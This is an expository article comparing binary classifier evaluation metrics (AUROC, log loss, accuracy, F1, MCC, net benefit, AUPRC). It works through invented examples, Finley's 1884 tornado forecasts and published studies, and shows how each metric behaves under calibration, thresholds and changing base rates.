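The first half of the claim follows from a proof in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* that the ROC curve of the true probability is nowhere below the curve of any other score, so no other score has a larger area under its curve. The proof relies on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classic theorem about statistical tests. By this lemma, flagging cases in order of their likelihood ratio catches the most positives at any given false positive rate, and the true probability puts cases in that same order.

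The second half follows because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing the calibrated model's probabilities by 100 doesn't change its AUROC, but it doubles the log loss from 0.071 to 0.145, well above the constant model's. Van Calster and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people each. The true probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.746, and so did eight distorted versions that kept the order. Log loss was 0.530 for the true probabilities and as high as 1.228 for the distorted ones. Two other versions changed the order, which lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.737 and 0.733.

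Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, treat ranking and calibration as different questions, so they don't regard it as a defect that AUROC doesn't measure calibration. Their toy example, with four cases and three labels, shows that a proper score can also fail to reflect differences in ranking. Two sets of predictions have the same Brier score, 0.271, but their AUROCs, averaged over the three labels, are 0.72 and 0.44.

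### When labels depend on each other

The optimality of the true probabilities has a catch in finite test sets, and it comes from the division by the number of pairs. Take two cases $i$ and $j$ with true probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$. Ranking $i$ above $j$ earns credit only if $i$ turns out positive and $j$ negative, and the credit is then $1/(n_+n_-)$, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. If the labels are independent, the expected credit for each order is

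$$b_{ij} = p_i(1-p_j)K, \qquad b_{ji} = p_j(1-p_i)K$$

The factor $K$ is the average of $1/(n_+n_-)$ given that one of the two cases is positive and the other negative. It is the same in both expressions because the labels of the remaining cases don't depend on which of the two is positive. Subtracting gives $b_{ij} - b_{ji} = K(p_i - p_j)$, so ranking the case more likely to be positive higher always increases expected AUROC.

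If labels depend on each other, $K$ can differ between the two orders, and the argument fails. Prati and Johari prove that the truthful order is still best with two or three cases. For any larger number of cases, they show that some pattern of dependence makes another order better. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) had already given a counterexample, in which the truthful order had an expected AUROC of 31/48 and another order had 33/48.

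A made-up case with four machines shows how this happens. Either A fails alone, with probability 0.49, or B and C fail together, with probability 0.51. D never fails. Ranking the machines by their true probability of failure puts B and C first, then A, then D. This order is perfect if B and C fail, but if A fails, it ranks only one of the three pairs correctly, so the expected AUROC is 0.51 + 0.49/3, or 0.673. Moving A to the top makes the order perfect if A fails, and it still ranks two of the four pairs correctly if B and C fail. The expected AUROC rises to 0.49 + 0.51/2, or 0.745, even though A is less likely to fail than B or C.

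The 2015 paper also describes two ways to avoid the problem. AUROC is proper if the forecaster knows the number of positives in advance, and the count of correctly ordered pairs, without the division, is always proper. For the four machines, that count averages 2.53 for the truthful order and 2.49 for the other. The problem is unlikely to matter for a test set of unrelated patients, but it could matter for outbreaks or for machines on one power supply, where a shared cause makes the number of positives vary widely.

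### Log loss as a training objective

Tafvizi and colleagues distrust log loss for a different reason, which is that some models are trained to minimise it and others aren't. They trained two models to predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and scored both on cases held out from training. One was a logistic regression, which minimises log loss. The other was a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown to reduce *Gini impurity*, a measure of how mixed the classes are within each branch.

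| Metric | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Gini impurity (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Each model clearly gets the best score on its own training objective. Tafvizi and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They consider AUROC a neutral metric for comparing the models because developers almost never train on it.

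The symmetry between Gini impurity and log loss is weaker than it looks, because only log loss is a proper score. Gini impurity was scored on test cases as one minus the probability given to the true class, which averages to the mean absolute gap between probability and outcome. Log loss is proper no matter how a model arrived at its probabilities, so the forest's 0.48 is evidence that its probabilities really were worse. Someone who needs only a ranking may not care, and could recalibrate both models on separate data before comparing their log losses. If the gap then closed, poor calibration was the cause.

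AUROC isn't guaranteed to be neutral either. Tafvizi and colleagues themselves cite methods that train models to maximise it. A team that tries a hundred models and keeps the one with the highest AUROC is also optimising for it, even if it trained none of them on it.

### Crossing curves and partial AUROC

If one model's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, that model catches more positives at every false positive rate and has a higher AUROC. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* calls one score more accurate than another only in this case. When two curves cross, each model is better at some false positive rates, but AUROC still ranks one above the other.

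The invented example can also include a *broad model* that gives one high score to 300 cases, including all 20 positives, and one low score to the other 700. It never misses a positive, but it can't narrow the search below 300 cases.

| | Calibrated model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.786 | 0.857 |
| Positives in the top 40, on average | 12 | 2.7 |
| Positives in the top 200, on average | 13.3 | 13.3 |
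| Positives in the top 300, on average | 14.2 | 20 |

The curves cross at a false positive rate of 0.19, which corresponds to checking 200 cases. A team that can check 40 would find fewer than a quarter as many positives with the higher-AUROC model as with the other model.

*Partial AUROC* is the area under only the part of the curve that matters to the user. Up to a false positive rate of 0.1, the calibrated model's average recall is 0.52 and the broad model's is 0.18, so partial AUROC correctly ranks the calibrated model higher for the team with 40 checks. In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues object to the full area because it treats all thresholds as equally relevant. They would choose models by a local AUROC or by net benefit averaged over clinically meaningful thresholds. The statistician David Hand goes further and calls the full area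 incoherent, because the error costs it implies differ from one model to the next.

Partial AUROC requires someone to choose the limits, and the choice can decide the result. In this example, the calibrated model has the larger partial area if the limit is a false positive rate below about 0.41, and the broad model does if the limit is higher. Van Calster and colleagues advise against partial AUROC for a related reason. They say that even a sensible-sounding requirement such as "at least 90% of cancers found" may require very different thresholds depending on the base rate and the false positive rate, and that some of those thresholds would make no medical sense. Partial AUROC is also harder to interpret. When they counted only the part of ADNEX's curve with a recall of at least 0.8, they got 0.14 out of a maximum of 0.2. This amounts to an average false positive rate of about 30% over that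 part of the curve, and the partial area is no longer the chance that a random positive outranks a random negative.

Limits are easier to defend when they are based on how many cases a team expects to check. A team that expects to check between 20 and 100 cases can average the number of positives found over that range, which gives 11.4 for the calibrated model and 4.0 for the broad one.

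## The case for scoring decisions at a threshold

People who favour threshold metrics argue that evaluators should judge a classifier by the decisions it leads to at the threshold its users will apply, such as whether a bank blocks a card payment or a surgeon operates. AUROC takes into account thresholds that nobody will use, and log loss depends on differences between probabilities even when they lead to the same action. For example, if a hospital refers every patient whose predicted risk is at least 10%, raising a prediction from 2% to 4% affects log loss but not whether the patient is referred.

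Accuracy is the simplest score of this kind. A reader needs no statistics to understand that a model got 964 cases out of 1,000 right. Chicco and Jurman (2020) argue against accuracy in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, but they first note that it has a value for every possible confusion matrix and extends to more than two classes. It also works for a system that answers only yes or no. Flores and colleagues want log loss or the Brier score when the right threshold is uncertain, but they accept a threshold metric when the evaluator knows the threshold and can decide each case independently. They then choose net benefit, and they regard accuracy as an unrealistic special case of it.

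### Finley's tornado forecasts

The best-known objection to accuracy dates from 1884. That spring Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day, for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, whether conditions favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results into one table:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
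| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months after he published his results, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that it was a "serious fallacy" to treat forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare. A forecaster who always said "no tornado", without "any study of the meteorological record", would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the same counts and calls the case a classic example in textbooks on forecast verification.

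Finley was less accurate than a forecaster who never warned of a tornado, because only 28 of his 100 warnings were right, and warnings raise accuracy only if more than half of them are. In his eight-hour forecasts for May, 8 of 10 warnings were right, and his accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 97.5% for never warning. His other warnings were informative too. A tornado followed 28% of all his warnings but only 0.9% of his all-clears. These rates are close to the two probabilities that the calibrated model gives in the invented example.

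Gilbert tried two replacements. The first was the number of correct warnings divided by the number of occasions with a warning, a tornado or both, which gave Finley 28/123, or 0.228. Gilbert was dissatisfied with this ratio because it depends on how common the event is, and for "no tornado" it is 0.966. For the second, he subtracted the 1.8 correct warnings Finley could have expected by chance from both the numerator and the denominator. This gave 0.216 for both "tornado" and "no tornado". M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician who joined the dispute, saw no point in averaging the success rates of such different forecasts at all, and wrote that correcting the average for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

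Language models can repeat Finley's result. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter model on 60 calls to a Lebanese helpline, of which 30% were high-risk. Before training on labelled calls, the model found none of the high-risk ones. Its reported F1 score equals that of a model that flags nothing, which implies an accuracy of 70%. After training, it found two thirds of the high-risk calls. Ma and colleagues reported accuracy for completeness but declined to use it to choose or compare models.

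### The costs behind accuracy

Suppose the costs of one false positive and one false negative add up to 1. The *cost ratio* $c$ is then the cost of a false positive, and a false negative costs $1-c$. Over $N$ cases the average cost is

$$C = \frac{c\,FP + (1-c)\,FN}{N}$$

When both errors cost the same, $c$ is one half and $C$ is half the error rate, so

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - 2C$$

Choosing the most accurate model minimises the total harm from errors if a missed positive is exactly as bad as a false alarm, but it may not if one is worse than the other. Flores and colleagues give the example of criminal sentencing, where accuracy would count wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

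In the invented test set, with a threshold of 0.5 and equal costs, the calibrated model's cost is 0.010 per case and the overconfident model's is 0.018. If a missed positive is nine times as bad as a false alarm, $c$ is 0.1 and the two figures are swapped.

The calibrated model does badly there only because 0.5 is the wrong threshold for those costs. Flagging a case whose true probability is $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)c$, and not flagging it has an expected cost of $p(1-c)$. Flagging has the lower expected cost whenever $p > c$, so the best threshold for calibrated probabilities is the cost ratio $c$. At a threshold of 0.1, the calibrated model flags the same 40 cases as the overconfident one, and its cost falls to the same 0.010.

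Murphy quotes Nichols, a contributor to the Finley dispute, who argued in 1890 that the more a correct warning is worth compared with the harm of a false one, the lower the probability needed to justify it. A probability high enough for a tornado warning "might not warrant an ordinary weather prediction".

### Balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient

Researchers who want to keep the confusion matrix but not accuracy usually turn to one of these:

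$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall} + (1 - \text{false positive rate})}{2}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

At a threshold of 0.5 all of them reverse the order that accuracy gives:

| | Calibrated model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.786 |
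| F1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| MCC | undefined | 0.408 |

The calibrated model flags nothing at this threshold, so precision is undefined. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but its formula in counts still gives 0. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) becomes zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman replace the empty cells with a tiny number and find that, as this number shrinks, the MCC tends to 0, the value expected from tossing a coin. Balanced accuracy needs no such convention as long as the test set contains both classes.

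Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negatives classified correctly. With 20 positives and 980 negatives, one missed positive lowers it as much as 49 false alarms. In 1884 the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed an equivalent measure for Finley's forecasts, recall minus the false positive rate, which came to 0.523. It is now often called the Youden index. Van Calster and colleagues object that choosing a threshold to maximise this index amounts to setting the threshold at the base rate, and treats recall and the false positive rate as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. For the overconfident model, balanced accuracy equals the AUROC because the model's ROC curve has only one point between its two ends.

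F1 leaves out true negatives, which can be an advantage when nobody can sensibly count them, as in searching a scan for lesions, a case that Van Calster and colleagues exempt from their criticism. But F1 depends on which class counts as positive. Swapping the labels raises the overconfident model's F1 from 0.40 to 0.98 without changing any of its decisions. Gilbert's complaint about his first ratio also applies to F1, because F1 equals $2v/(1+v)$, where $v$ is that ratio, so the two always rank models in the same order.

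Maximizing F1 also implies a threshold that has little to do with the harm each kind of error does. Flagging one more case of probability $p$ adds $2p$ to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if $p$ is more than half the current F1. For the calibrated model, whose best F1 is 0.40, the implied threshold is 0.20. For a model with a best F1 of 0.80, it would be 0.40, even if both models served the same patients and the errors did the same harm.

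MCC is the ordinary correlation coefficient between decisions and outcomes, each coded as 0 or 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and swapping the two labels doesn't change it. Doolittle proposed its square in 1885. Murphy reports that this square is 0.142 for Finley's forecasts, which corresponds to an MCC of 0.38.

### Whether MCC should replace AUROC

Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, recommend MCC as the standard metric in every scientific field. Their main argument is that a high MCC guarantees high recall, a low false positive rate, high precision, and a high share of true negatives among the unflagged cases, while a high AUROC guarantees nothing about precision. They also object that the area under the ROC curve includes a region where the model correctly classifies fewer than half the positives and fewer than half the negatives.

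One study trained random forests on three sets of medical records and averaged the results over 100 random splits. On the hepatitis C records, the AUROC was 0.781, but precision was close to zero and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.135. On the kidney disease records, the AUROC was 0.875 and the MCC was 0.128. The liver cancer records are weaker evidence that AUROC overstates performance, since the AUROC there was only 0.657. In about 70,000 simulated tasks, models with an AUROC near 1 had MCCs ranging from about 0.2 to 1.

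Every MCC in the medical examples is calculated at a threshold of 0.5, which Chicco and Jurman concede is a rule of thumb. A low MCC can therefore result from a poor model or from a poor threshold. The calibrated model's MCC is 0, by their convention, at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.408 at a threshold of 0.30, while its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is 0.786. They also say that MCC suits studies in which positives and negatives matter equally, but people who search for rare things seldom weigh the two equally.

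Van Calster and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a threshold implies particular error costs, but accuracy, F1, MCC and similar metrics don't use them. As a result, wrong probabilities can score better than the true ones. In their simulation, with a base rate of 30% and a threshold of 10%, the true probabilities had an average MCC of 0.190. A distorted version that predicted fewer than half as many positives as occurred had an MCC of 0.338. Its accuracy was also higher, 70.8% against 40.8%, and so was its F1. The problem doesn't arise for accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, or for balanced accuracy at a threshold equal to the base rate, but users rarely have reason to choose either threshold.

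This means that a low MCC at an arbitrary threshold is a poor reason to reject a model with a high AUROC. The complaint about AUROC and precision still stands, and checking precision and recall at the threshold users intend to apply would address it more directly.

### Net benefit and decision curves

*Net benefit* builds the costs into the score. For a threshold $t$ it is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

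At a threshold of 10%, the last fraction is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel one true positive. In the ovarian tumour example of Van Calster and colleagues, a surgeon who uses this threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. The researchers consulted clinicians from several countries, who considered thresholds from 5% (19 false positives per true positive) to 40% (1.5 per true positive) reasonable.

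At a 10% threshold, the calibrated and overconfident models flag the same 40 cases. Each has a net benefit of 0.012 − 0.028/9, or 0.0089, which is equivalent to finding 8.9 positives per 1,000 cases with no false alarms. A model is worth using at that threshold only if it beats both flagging nobody, which has a net benefit of 0, and flagging everybody, which has a net benefit of −0.089.

By the same calculation, Finley's 28 correct and 72 false warnings were worth as much as 20 correct warnings and no false ones. He clearly beat the forecaster who never warned, for anyone willing to accept nine false alarms per tornado. Never warning was better only for people who wouldn't act on a 28% chance of a tornado.

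Flores and colleagues prove that, when the threshold equals the cost ratio $c$, net benefit is the base rate minus $C/(1-c)$, so the model with the lowest cost $C$ has the highest net benefit. At a threshold of 0.5, net benefit is accuracy minus the share of negatives. It is 0 for the calibrated model and −0.016 for the overconfident one, so it ranks them in the same order as accuracy.

A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold. Four points from the curves of the invented models show where they part:

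| Threshold | Flag everyone | Calibrated model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0151 | 0.0151 | 0.0119 |
| 10% | −0.089 | 0.0089 | 0.0089 |
| 20% | −0.225 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 50% | −0.960 | 0 | −0.016 |

The models have the same net benefit at thresholds between 0.83% and 30%, because both flag the same cases. Above 30%, the calibrated model flags nobody, while the overconfident one still flags 40 people, of whom only 12 are positive. A user who trusted its score of 0.90 and acted at a threshold of 50% would do more harm than good. Miscalibration therefore lowers net benefit only at thresholds where it changes a decision, although it raises log loss regardless of the threshold.

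The recalibration of ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, shows the difference between net benefit and the other threshold metrics on real patients. At the 10% threshold Van Calster and colleagues got the following results, with the counts after recalibration worked out from the published rates:

| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumours flagged, of 434 | 414 | 427 |
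| Benign tumours flagged, of 460 | 164 | 269 |
| Accuracy | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| MCC | 0.625 | 0.480 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Recalibration added 13 true positives and 105 false positives, or about eight false positives for each true one. A surgeon who accepts nine false positives per true positive should slightly prefer the recalibrated model, which also has slightly higher net benefit. Someone who chose by accuracy, F1 or MCC would have kept the original model, which missed 13 more cancers.

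Net benefit assumes that users take the probabilities at face value. If they will tune the threshold on their own data, *expected cost* may suit them better, since the evaluator calculates it at the threshold that minimizes it. For ADNEX, expected cost was 0.355 before and after recalibration, while the best threshold rose from 6% to 15%.

A drawback of net benefit as a headline metric is that someone must first choose a threshold. If users have different thresholds, one model may have the higher net benefit at 5% and another at 40%, and combining these results into one number requires deciding how much weight to give each threshold. The values also look small when positives are rare, because the maximum is the base rate. Dividing by the base rate gives *standardised net benefit*, which is 0.44 for both invented models at 10%.

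### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Operators of rare-event detectors often can't quantify the harm of a missed positive, but they know roughly how many false alarms they can handle. A common metric for them is recall at a fixed false positive rate. The developer sets the threshold so that no more than, for example, 1% of negatives trigger an alarm, and reports the share of positives the detector catches. Because nearly all cases are negative, this limit almost fixes the daily workload. For 100,000 payments, it allows about 1,000 false alarms. Setting the threshold requires only negatives, which are plentiful.

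If two models have the same false positive rate on the same cases, the one with the higher recall raises the same number of false alarms and misses fewer positives, so it is better however harmful each kind of error is. The relative harm of the errors matters only for choosing the limit on the false positive rate.

With the false positive rate limited to 3%, the calibrated and overconfident models both have a recall of 60%. The broad model, despite its higher AUROC, can't flag its group of 300 without exceeding the limit, so its recall is 0. With a limit of 1%, the first two models also drop to 0, since flagging their top 40 cases produces a false positive rate of 2.9%. Such jumps are typical of models that give many cases the same score. Finer scores make the result less sensitive to the exact limit. Like AUROC, the metric doesn't detect miscalibration, because the threshold moves with the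 scores.

Van Calster and colleagues' objection to partial AUROC also applies to these fixed limits. At a 2% base rate, the calibrated model's 60% recall and 2.9% false positive rate produce 28 false alarms for 12 true ones, or just over two false alarms per true one. At a 0.02% base rate, the same recall and false positive rate would produce about 240 false alarms per true one. A team willing to accept nine false alarms per true one would use the model in the first population but reject it in the second.

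## How the share of positives changes each metric

Moving a detector to a new population can change its headline metric, even if the detector separates positives from negatives exactly as well as before. Whether the metric should change depends on its purpose. If it is used to compare how well two methods separate the classes, it shouldn't depend on the base rate. But a hospital deciding whether to act on a model's alarms needs a metric that drops where the disease is rarer, because a larger share of the alarms there will be false.

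In the invented test set, the calibrated model puts 60% of the positives and 2.86% of the negatives in its high group. Suppose these two rates stay fixed while the base rate $\pi$ changes. The precision of flagging the high group is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table applies the same reasoning to the other metrics. The log losses assume that each model's probabilities match the new base rate.

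| Base rate | 0.2% | 2% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| Precision | 4% | 30% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| MCC | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Average precision | 0.025 | 0.188 | 0.773 |
| Accuracy | 97.1% | 96.4% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy of flagging nobody | 99.8% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Log loss, calibrated model | 0.0115 | 0.0707 | 0.472 |
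| Log loss, constant model | 0.0144 | 0.0980 | 0.693 |

AUROC and balanced accuracy don't change with the share of positives because they depend only on how the scores are distributed within each class. Prati and Johari prove that this is the general condition for a measure of probabilities to be unaffected by the share of positives. The average squared error within either class meets this condition. The Brier score and log loss don't, because each weights its per-class averages by class size.

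Accuracy falls as positives become more common, even though the model goes from 2.7 percentage points less accurate than flagging nobody to 28.6 points more accurate. With a 10% threshold, the net benefit of flagging the high group rises from −0.0020 at a base rate of 0.2% (worse than flagging nobody) to 0.0089 at 2%.

The base rate can also change which model ranks first. The broad model, which puts every positive and 28.6% of the negatives in its high group, has a higher AUROC than the calibrated model at any base rate (0.857 against 0.786). Its average precision is much lower at 2% (0.067 against 0.188) but slightly higher at 50% (0.778 against 0.773). The ranking by log loss also reverses, again assuming that the probabilities match the base rate. The calibrated model is better at 2% (0.0707 against 0.0735), and the broad model is better at 50% (0.341 against 0.472). A developer who compares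 models by average precision or log loss on a balanced test set may therefore choose one that scores worse on the same metric where positives are rare.

### Skill scores and normalised entropy

The constant model's log loss is 48 times as high at a base rate of 50% as at 0.2%, so raw log losses from different datasets can't be compared. A skill score allows for this by using the constant model's loss, the entropy of the base rate, as its baseline:

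$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{log loss}}{-\pi\ln\pi - (1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}$$

At 2% this gives 0.28 for the calibrated model and −0.24 for the overconfident one. Zero has the same meaning in every dataset.

Values above zero still depend on the base rate. The calibrated model's skill is 0.20 when 0.2% of cases are positive, 0.28 at 2% and 0.32 at 50%, even though its true and false positive rates stay the same. Brier skill varies much more, from 0.02 to 0.17 to 0.38. A skill of 0.28 on one dataset and 0.32 on another is therefore weak evidence that the second model separates the classes better.

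The skill score also depends on the baseline. The formula uses the test set's own base rate, which gives the lowest log loss of any constant prediction. If a developer instead used a base rate of 1% from the training data, the baseline's loss on the invented test set would be 0.102, and the calibrated model's skill would rise to 0.31. A test set without positives has an entropy of zero, which leaves the skill score undefined.

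Advertising companies needed a measure like this because people click on few of the ads they see, and a click rate near zero makes almost any raw log loss look good. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) divides a model's log loss by that of a constant prediction at the average click rate and calls the ratio *normalised entropy*. Lower is better, and skill is one minus the ratio, so the calibrated model's normalised entropy is 0.72. The paper reports that decision trees combined with logistic regression outperformed either method alone by more than 3%, which Facebook's researchers considered a significant gain for a site that then had more than 750 million daily users and over a million advertisers.

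### Whether the negatives swamp log loss

People often object that averaging over all cases lets the majority class dominate the result. *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (Elor and Averbuch-Elor, 2022) describes a belief that both training and the usual metrics are biased towards the larger class. Accuracy gives some grounds for this belief, since the constant model scores 98% by getting only the negatives right.

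Under the constant model, most of the log loss comes from the positives. Each positive has a loss of 3.91 and each negative a loss of 0.02, so the 20 positives, which are 2% of the cases, contribute 78.2 of the total of 98.0, or 80%. At a base rate of 0.2%, the positives would contribute 86%. The loss on each positive is $-\ln\pi$, which grows as positives become rarer, while the combined loss on the negatives stays at about 1 per positive.

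For comparing models, the difference in their losses matters more than the totals. The calibrated model's total loss is 27.3 lower than the constant model's, and 25.5 of that comes from the positives. The negatives account for just over half of the overconfident model's loss, but nearly all of their share comes from its 28 false alarms.

The majority class does affect log loss strongly when a model overstates the risk across the whole class. If the calibrated model gave its low group a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.0083, the group's 952 negatives would add 40.9 to the total loss and its 8 positives would subtract 14.3. The net increase of 26.6 would erase almost all of the model's lead over the constant model. This penalty is appropriate because a probability of 0.05 for 960 cases implies 48 positives, and the group has 8.

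### AUROC or AUPRC for rare positives

Many researchers prefer AUPRC to AUROC when positives are rare, because AUROC doesn't reflect the low precision that often comes with rarity. Many of them cite *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006), which says that ROC curves can give "an overly optimistic view" when the classes are very unequal, because a large increase in false positives may barely change the false positive rate if there are many negatives.

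Davis and Goadrich also prove that, on a given test set, one model's ROC curve is never below another's if and only if its precision-recall curve is never below the other's. Two models with the same recall have the same number of true positives, so the one with fewer false positives has both a lower false positive rate and higher precision. The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves can therefore rank two models in opposite orders only if the models' curves cross.

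When two models' curves cross, AUROC and AUPRC can give very different comparisons of the models. In an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, the first model has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while the second has an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. The first model ranks over half of the positives near the top, which raises AUPRC far more than AUROC.

Software can also miscalculate AUPRC by joining distant points with straight lines, which is correct for ROC curves but not for precision-recall curves. In another example by Davis and Goadrich, with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, this mistake raises the calculated area from 0.031 to 0.50.

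#### The case for precision and recall

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give the fullest argument for switching from ROC to precision-recall curves. They simulated scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, and repeated this 1,000 times. One simulated classifier finds 500 of the 1,000 positives at a false positive rate of 0.16. It raises 160 false alarms with 1,000 negatives and 1,600 with 10,000, so precision falls from about 75% to about 25% while the ROC curve stays the same.

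They also compared real tools that search for the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that help regulate other genes. In one test set, 111 of 13,555 candidates (0.8%) were genuine. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC, 0.106, but an AUROC of only 0.772. For a biologist who can test only the best candidates, the AUPRCs provide information that the AUROCs don't.

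On an easier test set, with a base rate of 6.9%, MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.992 and an AUPRC of 0.945. The difference in base rate can't explain all of the drop in AUPRC to 0.106 on the harder set, because AUROC fell too. The easier set used shuffled gene sequences as negatives, while the harder set used real RNA candidates, which were more difficult to tell apart from the positives.

#### Replies in defence of AUROC

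In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) interpret the same behaviour the opposite way. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, with one positive for every 99, 9 or 1 negatives. Each classifier's typical AUROC was the same at all three ratios, whereas its AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting the base rate from the AUPRC, dividing the AUPRC by the base rate, or rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1 didn't remove the dependence, because the base rate affects each classifier differently. They conclude that having few positives doesn't inflate AUROC, which only seems inflated to people who take AUPRC as the standard.

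They also tested two methods of predicting which parts of an antibody bind to its target, on data with about 27% positives. The AUROCs were 0.89 and 0.87, and the AUPRCs were 0.74 and 0.65. Randomly resampling the negatives to make the classes equal in size left AUROC unchanged, so class imbalance wasn't the reason for the small gap in AUROC. When they restricted the comparison to false positive rates below 0.1, the gap in partial AUROC was 0.07. They recommend partial AUROC to people who care mainly about the highest-ranked predictions.

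Adding negatives leaves AUROC unchanged if their scores are distributed like those of the existing negatives. Richardson and colleagues show this by adding negatives in two ways. Negatives drawn at random from the existing ones didn't change AUROC, but repeated copies of the lowest-scoring negative raised it. Similarly, a study of where a species lives can get a higher AUROC if researchers widen the map to include places where the species obviously couldn't survive.

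In the invented test set, adding 9,000 negatives that score below all 1,000 existing cases raises the calibrated model's AUROC from 0.786 to 0.979, although its 40 top-ranked cases stay the same. Log-loss skill also rises, from 0.28 to 0.51, if the model gives the new cases probabilities close to zero. Average precision (AUPRC) stays at 0.188, so it is the safer metric when someone can make a test set look easier by adding obvious negatives.

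#### Which ranking mistakes count

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, locate the difference between the two areas in the way they weight false positives. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen positive and $P(s>t)$ the share of all cases that score above it. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(s>t)}\right]$$

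Dividing by $P(s>t)$ gives more weight to false positives near the top of the list, where few cases score higher.

Their second theorem concerns a *mistake*, meaning a negative ranked immediately above a positive. Correcting any mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but correcting one higher in the list raises AUPRC more. In a list of 1,000 cases with 20 positives and no ties, swapping a negative in first place with a positive in second adds 0.025 to average precision. Swapping a negative in 500th place with the last positive in 501st adds only 0.000004. Either swap adds 0.00005 to AUROC.

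The theorem is stated for every pair of mistakes, which is too strong. Suppose a list starts with ten negatives, followed by nine positives, one negative and one positive. Correcting the mistake in places 10 and 11 raises the precision at that positive from 1/11 to 1/10, a gain of 0.009. Correcting the one in places 20 and 21 raises it from 10/21 to 10/20, a gain of 0.024. The ordering holds if precision falls steadily down the list, as it usually does with a useful model.

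The third theorem applies to a population with two groups. If the model is calibrated for the group with fewer positives and that group's base rate is low enough, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be within the other group. McDermott and colleagues illustrated this by simulating groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly adjusting the rankings to improve either AUROC or AUPRC. Improving AUROC helped both groups about equally, while improving AUPRC mainly helped the 5% group. In the version where they improved AUPRC by choosing the best of 15 random reshufflings at each step, the AUROC of the 1% group fell.

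The evidence from real data is weaker. The experiments used four public datasets, with sex and race as the group attributes, to test whether choosing models by AUPRC favoured the group with the higher base rate. Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. The tendency to favour the higher-base-rate group grew with the difference between base rates, but the rank correlation of 0.905 comes from only eight combinations of dataset and attribute. These results support a warning about groups with very different base rates, but they don't establish how large the harm usually is.

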